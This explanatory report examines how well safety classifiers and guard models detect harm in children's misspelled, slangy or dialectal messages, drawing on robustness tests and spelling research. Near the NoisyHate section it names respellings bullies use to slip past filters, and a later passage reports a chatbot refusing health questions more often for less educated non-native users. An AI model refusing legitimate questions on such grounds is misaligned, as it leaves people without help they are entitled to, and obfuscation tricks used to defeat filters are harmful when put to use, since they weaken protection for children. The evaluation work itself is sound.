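# How reliably safety classifiers handle text written by children

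## Safety classifiers, their errors, and how children write

A safety classifier is a program that labels a message or conversation as harmful or harmless, often with a category (such as bullying, self-harm or sexual content) and a score. Social networks, games, school software companies and chatbot makers use safety classifiers because their staff cannot read all the text that passes through. When a classifier flags a message, the service may block it, show the writer a helpline number, or send the text to a human moderator. Children are among the people these programs are meant to protect. One of the dangers is grooming, in which an adult builds trust with a child in order to abuse the child sexually.

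Developers built and tested most safety classifiers on text by adults. Children misspell, abbreviate, drop punctuation, send very short messages and often mix languages, and their slang changes fast. A classifier built on adult prose could plausibly make more mistakes with such text, and these mistakes could most affect the children whose writing differs most from adult prose. Neither is certain, because current language models were trained on enormous amounts of informal text, and a badly spelled message can still be easy to classify.

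### Kinds of safety classifier

A safety classifier takes in a piece of text, which can be one message, a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a run of messages. For example, the OpenAI moderation system described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) predicts whether a text falls into each of eight categories. Five are broad (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm, harassment) and three are severe subcategories, one of them sexual content involving minors. Somebody then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the service flags a text. A message that scores 0.6 for self-harm is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.8.

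The simplest design is a word list. The program searches the text for listed words or phrases and flags any match. Anyone can inspect the list, but the matching ignores context, and it misses a word with one changed letter unless that spelling is also listed.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label a large set of texts, and training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. Many trained classifiers start from BERT, a fairly small language model that Google released in 2018. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from large providers' ready-made services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, where the customer sends text and gets back a score but cannot inspect the classifier. In both cases, the score is compared with a fixed threshold.

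Guard models are safety classifiers built from a language model, and they usually check what users write to a chatbot and what it answers. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among the current ones and introduces another for finance, medicine and law. A guard model starts with the language model's general command of language, which safety training examples alone could not supply.

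Finally, an operator can instruct a general language model, with no special training for moderation, to accept or reject a text. Kumar and colleagues note that how well this works depends heavily on the wording of the instruction, and they put the typical running time at five to ten times that of a trained classifier. A game company with millions of short chat lines an hour has a strong reason to run something smaller and faster, so a good result for the best language model may be weak evidence about the program that checks a ten-year-old's messages.

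### Measuring the mistakes

Suppose a service runs 10,000 messages through a classifier, and careful reviewers read all of them and find 100 that are truly harmful. The base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful before any filtering, is 1%. The table gives invented counts at two thresholds.

| | Truly harmful (100) | Truly harmless (9,900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged at threshold 0.5 | 80 | 198 |
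| Passed at threshold 0.5 | 20 | 9,702 |
| Flagged at threshold 0.8 | 60 | 40 |
| Passed at threshold 0.8 | 40 | 9,860 |

Take the lower threshold first.

- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 80 of 278, or 29%.
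- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which here gives 0.42.

Kumar and colleagues define the same quantities as probabilities. Their "residual risk" is the probability that the system accepts an item given that it is harmful, which equals one minus recall. They use a version of F1 that gives more weight to the larger class, reasoning that harmless requests are more common in practice.

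Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here because almost all messages are harmless. This classifier labels 97.8% of messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Markov and colleagues found a similar problem when they audited their human labellers. Agreement on randomly chosen items could look arbitrarily high because almost all the items were harmless, so the researchers instead computed F1 on samples rich in likely harmful text.

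Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false positive rate to 0.4%, doubles precision to 60% and raises F1 to 0.60. But the classifier then misses 40 harmful messages instead of 20. If those messages are from children asking for help, and a counsellor reviews each flagged message, the original threshold is arguably better despite its lower F1.

Differences in base rate make results even harder to compare. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of user prompts sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm. If the invented classifier screened a million prompts at that rate, with the same 80% recall and 2% false positive rate, it would catch 320 of the 400 real cases and raise 19,992 false alarms, for a precision of about 1.6%. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.88. Precision and F1 change with the base rate, while recall and the false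 positive rate stay the same as long as the messages are of the same kind.

An average over all users can hide poor performance on one group. For example, a classifier might catch 75 of 90 harmful messages from adults and 5 of 10 from children. Its recall would be 83% for adults and 50% for children, but the published figure for all users would be 80%.

### What children's writing looks like

The best figures on spelling come from schools. Bahr, Silliman and colleagues (2012), in *Linguistic Pattern Analysis of Misspellings of Typically Developing Writers in Grades 1–9*, collected a story and an expository piece from 888 pupils, roughly a hundred in each grade. Pupils misspelled 23% of their words in grade 1 (age six or seven), 14% in grade 3, 9% in grade 4, 3% in grade 5, and 2 or 3% in grades 6 to 9. Lexercise's *Guidelines for interpreting the % of misspelled words in writing samples*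 reproduces these percentages.

British data from older pupils are consistent with that plateau. According to *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, Mitton's 1987 collection of essays by 15-year-olds had 4,218 errors in 170,016 words, or 2.5%. In *All the right letters*, Elliott and Johnson (2008) found 345 errors in 11,730 words of exam writing by 16-year-olds, or 2.9%, with more errors at each lower exam grade. A typical teenager therefore misspells about one word in forty when writing for school, compared with about one in five for a typical seven-year-old. Weak spellers of any age misspell well above the average rate for their year.

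These rates do not carry over between languages or tasks. In *Spelling Performance of Portuguese Children*, pupils misspelled 73% of dictated words in grade 2, 47% in grade 4 and 33% in grade 6, but children taking dictation cannot avoid hard words. In *The Impact of Orthography on Text Production in Three Languages*, Llaurado and Dockrell (2020) gave the same writing task to 284 primary pupils in England, Catalonia and Spain. The Spanish children misspelled the smallest share of words, as expected, because Spanish letters and sounds match almost one to one.

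Most of the misspellings sound like the intended word. The Portuguese second-graders spelled 41% of dictated words wrongly but in a way that would sound right, and 18% in a way that would not. By grade 6 the figures were 17% and 4%. The 16-year-olds in Elliott and Johnson's sample wrote "agen", "cud", "docters" and "torck" (talk). *Who's the Best Detective?* (2023), a study of written answers to maths questions, reports that fourth-graders also run words together or split them apart. In Mitton's essays, 40% of errors produced another real word, and words that sound alike or nearly alike made up close to 60% of all errors. A program that looks for misspellings by checking each word against a dictionary will miss "there" written for "their".

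School essays are a poor guide to chat. To study chat, researchers rely on data donation, in which people export their own messages and consent to share them. In *WhatsApp with social media slang?*, Verheijen compared Dutch WhatsApp messages collected in 2015 from two age groups. Most of the difference is in textisms, which are respellings typical of chat. *Does Net-Speak Experience Interfere With the Processing of Standard Words?* gives English examples such as "msg", "u", "2day", "goin" and "soooo".

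| Per 10,000 words of WhatsApp | Ages 12–17 | Ages 18–23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textisms | 1,131 | 728 |
| Omitted words | 621 | 493 |
| Interjections | 485 | 304 |
| Borrowings from other languages | 195 | 145 |
| Typing errors | 138 | 58 |
| Typed emoticons (emoji not counted) | 84 | 102 |
| Misspellings | 25 | 13 |

In Verheijen's data, the medium had a larger effect than age on nearly every feature. Teenagers aged 12 to 17 used 1,864 textisms per 10,000 words in MSN chats and 565 on Twitter, where strangers could read their posts. Markov and colleagues point out that public training sets often come from Twitter and Wikipedia. Even if a developer adds teenagers' tweets to the training data to cover how they write, those tweets contain textisms at about half the density of their WhatsApp messages.

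The largest collection, described in *Adolescents’ social background and non-standard writing in online communication* (Hilte, Vandekerckhove and Daelemans, 2018), contains 2,885,084 tokens (words, emoticons and loose punctuation marks) in 488,014 posts by 1,384 Flemish teenagers aged 13 to 20, or about six tokens a post. Non-standard words made up 14% of tokens among pupils on the academic school track and almost 18% on the technical and vocational tracks. Emoticons and emoji ranged from 3.5% on the technical track to 9% on the vocational one. *Modeling Non-Standard Language Use in Adolescents’ CMC*, by the same researchers, analyzes the same chats and counts eleven features together, including repeated letters, capitals for emphasis, emoji, abbreviations and English words. The 13-to-16-year-olds used significantly more of these features than the 17-to-20-year-olds.

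The use of non-standard words also varied with social background. Hilte and colleagues found that these words made up 12.7% of tokens from academic-track pupils with professional parents and Dutch-speaking homes, and 21.9% from vocational pupils with working-class parents and homes without Dutch. The vocational group had eight teenagers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it suggests that one standard of "normal" text may fit some children much worse than others.

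Chat messages mostly lack punctuation. Writers drop capitals and apostrophes and use "lol" or a smiley in place of a full stop, as a researcher describes in The Conversation's *Text-messaging isn’t, like, ruining young people’s grammar*. A program then loses the clues to where one thought ends and the next begins.

These collections offer less evidence on code-switching, the use of two or more languages or dialects within one conversation or sentence. *Manifold code-mixing in computer-mediated communication* (Verheijen and van Hout, 2022) concludes that Dutch-speaking teenagers often use English words and phrases in their messages, but that English has not replaced Dutch there. The Flemish chats contain some heavier mixing, for instance between teenagers who share Arabic at home. But 89% of that corpus comes from homes where people speak only Dutch, so it is a poor basis for estimating how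 bilingual children write to each other.

### Slips and style

The non-standard forms in a child's message are either errors that the child does not notice or a style that the child has chosen and could stop using.

Van Dijk, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Texting Language on Grammar and Executive Functions*, counted textisms, spelling errors and typing slips separately in messages that 55 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 wrote for the experiment. About 13% of words were textisms, 2.5% were spelling errors and 2.8% were typing slips. Children who left out more words did better on a grammar test, which suggests that they knew what they were leaving out. Two other findings are consistent with this. Only two of the 345 errors in Elliott and Johnson's exam scripts were text-speak ("thanx" and "u"), so the pupils evidently kept their chat style out of the exam. In an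 experiment by Verheijen and Spooren, reported in *Impact of WhatsApp on School Writing and Spelling*, adolescents who had just been using WhatsApp made fewer misspellings in a story than others did.

People with dyslexia do not consciously detect errors as they read, according to *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015). The paper's samples of children's errors include run-together words ("alot") and split words ("mis understanding"). A child with dyslexia therefore cannot correct a message by rereading it, however important the message is.

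Nobody can classify every nonstandard form as either accidental or deliberate. *do i know its wrong*, a study by Kemp, Wood and Waldron of 244 British children, adolescents and young adults, describes the grammar violations in text messages as both. Writing "im" without an apostrophe, for example, could be either. Researchers also differ in what they count as a misspelling. Verheijen counted only a short list of notorious mistakes and classed other odd spellings as textisms, which partly explains why the misspelling figures in the WhatsApp table are so small.

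The distinction between style and unnoticed errors probably matters a good deal for a classifier. Millions of people write "u" and "gonna", so these forms appear in training data and a model can learn them like any other word. An unnoticed error may be unique to one child. One of the 16-year-olds wrote "nufse" for "nervous", a string that may never have appeared in a model's training data. A single error should therefore be harder to handle than a single stylistic form. Such errors are much rarer than style in teenagers' chat, but they are common among seven-year-olds.

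These figures have limits. The chat collections date from 2009 to 2016, and phone keyboards, autocorrect and emoji have changed since. People also write differently when they know a researcher will read the result. Textisms made up 24% of words in the messages van Dijk and colleagues obtained from 35 children's own messaging, nearly double the rate in the messages written for the experiment. The samples also lean towards children who write without special difficulty. Bahr and colleagues studied typically developing pupils, and van Dijk and colleagues left out bilingual children and children with autism or attention deficit disorder, though they kept seven with dyslexia.

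### From a child's spelling to a wrong label

There is little direct evidence on how children's writing might make a safety classifier fail. In *Who's the Best Detective?*, GPT-3 was used to identify incoherent answers among fourth-graders' replies to maths questions. Its precision was significantly better on answers without child spelling errors, except for two question types with few responses. For one other type, the study attributes the difficulty partly to the question itself. Detecting incoherence is a different task from detecting danger, and GPT-3 is many generations behind current models. The steps below are hypotheses, each with a testable consequence.

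In two invented examples, a child grumbling about school writes "im gona die if we hav a nother test 2moro lol", and a child in serious distress writes "i dont wana be hear any mor evry1 wud be beter of".

A word list misclassifies both. It flags the grumble for the word "die". It misses the cry for help because no single word in it is alarming, and the phrases that might be listed ("be here anymore", "better off") are spelled differently there.

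Trained classifiers and language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary instead of looking up whole words. The vocabulary contains common words whole, and other words are built from fragments. "Tomorrow" is typically one piece, while "2moro" may become "2", "mor" and "o", none of which relates to time. The exact split differs from model to model. The model can often recover the meaning from the surrounding text, but each misspelled word nearby gives it less context to use. Researchers call a form like "2moro" an out-of-vocabulary word when it is missing from a model's reference word list.

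The effect of misspellings depends on which words they affect. In the grumble, the frightening word is short, common and correctly spelled, while some of the words that make the message harmless (another test, tomorrow) are misspelled. In the cry for help, the misspellings are in the phrases that carry the meaning. The same kind of spelling could therefore cause a false alarm in one message and a miss in the other, and the total number of flags might barely change. A test of this hypothesis has to report recall and the false positive rate separately.

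Correcting the spelling first is difficult because misspelled words are hard to find automatically. Hilte and colleagues used a dictionary-based program to find non-standard Dutch words. In a hand-checked sample, it flagged 210 words, 199 of them correctly (95% precision), but the sample contained 285 non-standard words, so recall was only 70%. More than half of the missed words were forms that also exist in standard Dutch, such as "me" for "met" (with). The English "hear" for "here" poses the same problem, and in the cry for help it replaces the word that matters most.

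Words can also change meaning after training ends. Choi and colleagues give a parallel from finance, where a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender credits to an asset. Asking how to hide large haircuts in this sense is asking for help with deception, but a guard model trained only on the barber's sense may let the request through. Teenage slang could cause errors in both directions, as innocent words acquire harmful uses and violent words become exaggerations, like "die" in the grumble. If this is a real source of error, a classifier should get worse at slang in the months after its training, while its performance on plain misspellings should stay about the same.

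Short posts also give a classifier little context. At six tokens a post, the cry for help could easily arrive as two messages, "i dont wana be hear any mor" and then "evry1 wud be beter of". A classifier that scores each post alone would have to score the second without the first, which shows what would supposedly make everyone better off. Recall should therefore rise when the classifier also receives the preceding messages, and it should rise more for children than for adults, who write longer messages.

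Labelling errors may be the most serious problem, because a classifier learns them and testing may not reveal them. Markov and colleagues observe that labellers from different social and cultural backgrounds disagree, and that vague instructions leave them to rely on their own judgement. An adult in a hurry might take "be hear" to mean that a bored child wants to leave the classroom, and label the message harmless. The classifier then learns the misreading, and if the same adults also labelled the test set, the test counts it as correct.

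Language models now do much of this labelling. Choi and colleagues had three models assign a harm category to each item in their training data, and kept an item only if at least two chose the same one. The models came from different developers so that they would be less likely to share a misunderstanding. But they can still agree on a wrong label if they all lack the same knowledge, and the rule discards ambiguous items, which might be the most typical ones in a set of children's messages. Choi and colleagues also had specialists in each field check the examples in their test set, and for children's messages the equivalent specialists would be young people.

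A classifier can also learn accidental patterns in its training data. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's system labelled the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They reduced the problem by adding matched harmful and harmless sentences. Self-harm text was so scarce that they had a language model write some. They give a sample instruction for a forum post by a "young teenager" at a writing level of "average, some errors". This is a sensible way to include children's voices in the data, but if harmful examples in that voice greatly outnumber harmless ones, a classifier could come to treat poor spelling as a warning sign and wrongly flag more harmless messages that contain misspellings.

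Large language models, however, have been trained on a vast amount of misspelled text, and the strongest current ones would probably read both invented messages correctly. If so, misspelling is mainly a problem for small, cheap classifiers. Slang, missing context and wrong labels would remain problems even with better models, because the needed information is absent from the input or wrong in the training data.

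### Three tasks

Results about "children and safety classifiers" mix three different jobs, and the child's spelling matters to a different degree in each.

A safety classifier can be used to judge what a child writes, such as a disclosure of self-harm, a question to a chatbot, or an insult to a classmate. The points above about spelling and style apply fully here.

**Judging what others write to the child.** If the sender is an adult or a chatbot, the child's spelling hardly matters. In the formal model in Kuamr and colleagues, the filter checks only the language model's answer, so a child's misspelled question can affect the filter's decision only by changing that answer. When the sender is another child, as in most school bullying, the difficulties of children's writing return. A classifier that does well at one job may not do equally well at another. On the specialist test set of Choi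 and colleagues, their guard model beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on users' prompts and by up to 15.3% on chatbots' responses.

Grooming is the main example of a harm that has to be judged from a whole conversation, because each message may be innocent and only the sequence shows what the adult is doing. If a classifier scores messages one at a time with a false positive rate of 2%, and its errors are independent, a harmless chat of 100 messages has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. A system for conversations therefore has to combine evidence from many messages, including the child's. In much of the research on grooming detection, the child's messages come from decoys, adults who pose as children to catch offenders, so a classifier may score well without being tested on any real child's writing.

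## Tests that add misspellings and low-literacy writing

Researchers isolate the effect of spelling by misspelling texts with known labels and running the same classifier on both versions. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) did this for Polish in *PL-Guard*. Their 900-item test set has 50 items for each of 14 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, and 200 harmless items. Human annotators checked the labels. An altered copy of each item has 1 to 20 random changes, including missing Polish accents, neighbouring-key typos, swapped, dropped or added letters, and the errors that scanning software makes on printed pages.

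The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. The researchers gave the GPT models only written instructions, and the table shows results for the instruction that worked best on clean text. The last three classifiers appear twice, once trained on 6,487 hand-checked Polish items and once on those plus about 143,000 more, most of them machine-translated. PLLuM is a Polish adaptation of the language model Llama, and HerBERT is a small Polish model related to BERT.

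| Classifier | Clean | Altered | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 | +0.013 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.852 | 0.769 | −0.083 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.841 | 0.542 | −0.299 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.859 | 0.803 | −0.056 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | −0.080 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | −0.057 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | −0.091 |
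| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
| Llama Guard 3, hand-checked data | 0.889 | 0.782 | −0.107 |
| Llama Guard 3, all data | 0.938 | 0.814 | −0.124 |
| PLLuM, hand-checked data | 0.815 | 0.721 | −0.094 |
| PLLuM, all data | 0.929 | 0.748 | −0.181 |
| HerBERT, hand-checked data | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
| HerBERT, all data | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |

Most classifiers' scores fell by 0.04 to 0.12. GPT-4.1's score fell far more under all three instructions the researchers tried. Its score on the altered text is not far above 0.438, which a program would get by calling everything harmful.

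Macro F1 does not show which mistakes GPT-4.1 made. With 700 harmful and 200 harmless items, a classifier scores about 0.542 whether it misses 58% of the harmful items and raises no false alarms, or catches every harmful item but flags 89% of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1's score for naming the right hazard also fell, from 0.777 to 0.519, which fits missed harm better than false alarms. Still, the published scores are not enough to tell which failure occurred, and a service would need opposite remedies for the two.

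The results also count against the idea that misspelling is mainly a problem for small classifiers. HerBERT is the smallest of the three trained models, and its score fell the least on altered text, partly because its training items came from the same source as the test. On a Polish translation of the WildGuard test, HerBERT trained with the hand-checked data scored 0.678, while Llama Guard trained with the same data scored 0.794. Adding the translated data to HerBERT's training slightly raised its score on clean text but cut its score on altered text from 0.913 to 0.879, so more training data did not by itself make it more robust. GPT-4.1-nano's small gain could easily be due to chance.

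Language models wrote most of the test items, and software inserted the errors. One altered word is "oprDogramowania", the Polish word for "software" with a capital D added in the middle, which few people would type by accident. The test is good evidence that scrambled characters can change a classifier's decisions, but weaker evidence of how it handles text from any particular group of writers.

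### Misses and false alarms

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tests how ordinary slips, such as typos and wrong capitals, affect a probe, a simple classifier that here detects malicious requests from a language model's internal activations. Changing about three characters per request lowered the probe's AUC (the chance that it scores a random malicious request above a random harmless one) by only 0.55 percentage points. But the extra mistakes at a fixed threshold were mostly missed malicious requests, because malicious requests dropped below the threshold more readily than harmless ones rose above it.

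The Russian guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) missed more harmful text and raised more false alarms on harmless text when the text was altered. Its F1 for harmful text fell from 0.938 on clean text to 0.844 on altered text. Informal rewriting hurt performance most, and the model missed 30.7% of harmful requests rewritten this way. Of the alterations in these tests, informal rewriting is probably the closest to how teenagers write in chat.

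Two older tests of hate and abuse detectors measure only recall, because all their misspelled items are harmful. In *HateCheck* (2020), the best of four detectors caught 89% of hateful sentences with swapped letters, 80% of those with words run together ("Deathto all") and 74% of those with missing letters. Another of the four caught none of the sentences with missing letters. Fourth-graders often run words together, so the 80% figure is somewhat relevant to children's writing, though these detectors are now outdated.

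*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) used respellings that people had posted on social media. The researchers replaced one word in each toxic comment, choosing one that strongly affected a BERT classifier's score, and crowd workers removed implausible respellings. At a threshold of 0.5, Google's Perspective API caught 81% of the original comments and 67% of the altered ones. Changing one word caused this drop, which supports the idea that where misspellings occur matters more than how many there are. The respellings include "5tupid" and "st*pid", which people write to get past filters, so the result applies better to a bully avoiding detection than to a child who cannot spell.

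### Ordinary typos in other tasks

Three further studies measured how typing errors affect a wider range of models. None tested harm detection, but they show which models have trouble with typing errors and which errors cause it.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated four errors people make on a physical keyboard, which were hitting a neighbouring key, dropping a letter, adding a letter, and swapping two letters typed by different hands. They put these errors into 10%, 40% or 70% of words and tested 18 open models in 12 languages. Every model family got worse as the errors increased. Scores fell most on maths problems and fairly little on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the task most like moderation. Larger models were somewhat more robust. With errors in 10% of words, the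 largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its score and the smallest lost 9.9%. Losses also varied by language, with Qwen models losing 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

The 10% rate is the relevant one for most children, because fourth-graders misspell close to 10% of the words in their school writing. Even first-graders misspell well below 40%.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested how well 41 open models sort voice assistant requests into 60 types, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that were reasonably accurate on clean text, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to about 26 percentage points. Accuracy on clean text did not predict how much a model lost. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests and lost 11.7 points, while its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost 1.3. The study used 500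 requests and one random set of typos, so the ranking could change on a rerun, but a spread this wide probably would not disappear. A vendor's accuracy figure for well-spelled text is therefore poor evidence of how accurate its classifier is on badly spelled text.

Lower case and missing punctuation are among the most visible features of chat. In that study, lower case did not reduce accuracy, and removing punctuation changed it by a fraction of a point on average.

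*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) reports the smallest losses, in an audit of two models that choose among options supplied by the customer. On voice-assistant requests in Portuguese and English, typos, alone or mixed with other noise, lowered the accuracy of the commercial model Jev by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The open model Laya lost 4.6 to 9.6 points as released, and 2.4 to 5.7 after extra training on the task.

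Brom also set confidence thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of the decisions above the threshold would be correct. On noisy text, Jev did not reliably meet this target in 9 of 12 conditions, and the retrained Laya did not in 11 of 12. *Latent Undertow* shows the same pattern, in which average performance barely changes but a threshold chosen on clean text no longer works as intended. A safety classifier's threshold determines whether anyone looks at a message, so this seems more worrying than losing a point or two of accuracy.

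*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), by contrast, reports that a language-model-based system for scoring written answers gave almost the same average scores until about 30% of characters were wrong. If errors fall at random, at that rate roughly five out of six five-letter words contain at least one. The system's designers wanted it to ignore spelling, and a stable average can hide changes in individual scores that cancel out. Even so, a language model can evidently tolerate very bad spelling when the task allows it.

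### Limited English and little schooling

Research on less fluent writers mostly concerns the quality of chatbots' replies. It provides only indirect evidence about harm detection, because a chatbot can reply poorly to a message that a safety classifier labels correctly, or reply well to one that the classifier mislabels.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English at four levels of fluency, and collected replies from 34 open models. Reply quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each step up in one aspect of fluency, and by about 0.21 points when the model was ten times larger. Spelling and punctuation had one of the two largest effects, which fits poorly with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than organization and vocabulary. Another language model graded the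 replies, and its grades agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, separated the effects of learner English from those of typos. Their software rewrote exam questions in the style of beginning English learners with eight different first languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

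| Version of the questions | ChatGPT-5.2 | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard English | 85.7 | 69.2 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 84.9 | 58.7 |
| Typos in 70% of words | 80.8 | 50.1 |
| Learner English, no typos | 68.8–73.7 | 47.6–50.2 |
| Learner English, typos in 70% of words | 64.1–68.3 | 41.9–42.8 |

Typos at the rate typical of fourth-graders lowered ChatGPT-5.2's exam score by less than one point and the much smaller Llama model's by more than ten. This supports the view that strong models mostly cope with misspelling, at least on this exam. Learner English lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score far more. Some of that drop may come from the rewriting, because replacing an exact term with a beginner's word can make an exam question ambiguous. When Liu and colleagues instead tested whether models followed precise instructions, heavy typos hurt ChatGPT-5.2 more than learner English did.

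In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each question and kept the question's wording the same. The biographies described users with more or less schooling and native or non-native English. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately for users with less education and for non-native speakers. The drop was largest for non-native speakers with less education.

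The study's refusal results are its closest evidence on safety filtering. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. Claude refused to answer some of these users on topics such as anatomy, women's health and drugs, but answered other users. If a current chatbot treated childish writing as a sign of a less capable user, it could also refuse a child's health question. That is speculation, since the models date from 2024 and the study did not vary spelling.

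For writers with dyslexia there seems to be no comparable experiment, either on answer quality or on harm detection.

### Keyboard slips and children's spelling

Most of the errors in these tests imitate typing mistakes. Hahn, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, distinguish swapped letters, which mostly come from typing, from misspellings by writers who are unsure how a word is spelled. For example, a typist may mistype "said" as "sadi" or "saod", while a seven-year-old who is unsure of the spelling may write "sed".

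Children's spelling errors differ from slips in ways that could matter to a classifier. The simulation by Zhao and colleagues picks long words more often than short ones, as real slips do, but children also misspell short, irregular words such as "said" and "could". A slip usually changes one letter, but one 16-year-old spelled "nervous" as "nufse", which no single slip would produce. Children's errors are also often real words, such as "hear" for "here", which random letter changes rarely produce. A child who believes that "sed" is correct will probably write it every time, so a correct spelling elsewhere in the message is less likely to help the classifier. Spelling also determines how a model splits a word into pieces, so a phonetic error and a slip in the same word can give the model quite different input.

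Familiar errors may well be easier to handle, and none of this establishes that children's errors are harder. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model maths problems with errors in 10% of the words. It scored 54 with keyboard-like slips and 53 with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, but only 47 with letters changed without regard to the keyboard. They suggest that the realistic errors had appeared in models' training data. If so, "sed" and "cud", which many people have typed, should reduce performance less than random noise does, and "nufse" should reduce it more. Tests with random slips would then exaggerate the problem for children who make common misspellings and understate it for the weakest spellers.

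No computer science preprint appears to test harm detection on real children's writing errors, though education or medical journals may contain such a test. The nearest substitute is *Who's the Best Detective?*, which tests GPT-3 on fourth-graders' maths answers. A better test could use the material in *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia*, which draws on 2,654 English and 1,171 Spanish errors from texts by children with dyslexia. According to the paper, such errors differ from ordinary misspellings, and some involve the wrong ending, as in "warnment" for "warning". Adding these errors to an existing safety test would take little effort, but it would not reproduce children's vocabulary or how they talk about things that frighten them.

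### Spelling correction and noisy training

An operator can correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. The four spelling correctors that Ye and colleagues tested on their altered comments restored the original word in 58% to 76% of cases. Dropped letters were difficult to correct, and the best corrector restored 75% of those words while the others restored about half. The test also made correction easier because each comment had only one misspelled word. In a message such as "i dont wana be hear any mor", the neighbouring words that a corrector would use as clues are misspelled too.

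Correction can also remove information. Ye and colleagues point out that changing "democRATs" back to "democrats" makes the comment less toxic. In a child's message, the corrector might similarly replace slang with a standard word that looks like it. A cautious operator could score both the original and the corrected text and flag the message if either score is above the threshold. This never lowers recall, but it requires running the classifier twice per message and can nearly double the false positive rate if the two versions cause different false alarms.

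The alternative is noisy training, in which developers misspell some of the training examples. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier work in which this reduced the damage from corrupted text. Brom tested it on Laya by applying random typing noise to half of the training items. In Portuguese, accuracy on noisy text rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text, so the method recovered about half of the loss. Accuracy on clean text did not fall, and the method needed no new labels. The gain in English was smaller, at 0.8 points.

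That experiment used the same kind of noise for training and testing. It is unknown whether training on keyboard slips would help a classifier handle spellings like "sed" or "nufse", and developers who want it to handle them would probably have to train it on phonetic errors. They would also have to misspell harmful and harmless examples equally often, so that the classifier does not learn to treat bad spelling as a sign of harm.

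Training on noisy text can also lower accuracy on clean text. In another of Brom's experiments, Laya was trained to recognize fake news in Portuguese, and removing the punctuation from the test articles lowered its accuracy by 34 points. The fake articles in the training data had more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and the model relied on them. After training on text without punctuation or capitals, its accuracy on such text rose from 61% to 93%, but its accuracy on the original articles fell from 98% to 91%. A safety classifier trained on tidy adult prose could also rely on punctuation, which would make it less accurate on the unpunctuated messages that children send.

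The threshold still needs resetting with either remedy. Brom advises choosing it on examples that resemble the real traffic, including its errors. For a children's service, that means collecting and labelling messages written by children, which is much harder than running a typo generator.

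## Tests on dialect and mixed languages

A spelling corrector can fix misspelled words, but it doesn't help with dialect and may distort it. A Singaporean teenager who writes in Singlish, a variety of English with words and grammar from Malay, Chinese and Tamil, isn't making mistakes that need correcting. The classifier has to be trained on the dialect or be able to handle it without that training.

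### A classifier built for Singapore

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built for local speech. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A very small network then turns those numbers into a probability that the text is unsafe, plus scores for six kinds of harm. Only the small network needs training, which takes under two minutes.

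The training set has 26,207 texts, and 20,333 of them are comments from Singaporean forums. The developers compared six language models with six human annotators, kept the three models whose labels best matched the annotators', and used them to label all the texts.

The table gives F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5. The Singlish and Tamil texts come from RabakBench, a Singaporean test set, and the English texts from OpenAI's moderation test set.

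| Classifier | Singlish | Tamil | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LionGuard 2 | 0.881 | 0.666 | 0.705 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.696 | not supported | 0.774 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.660 | 0.487 | 0.706 |
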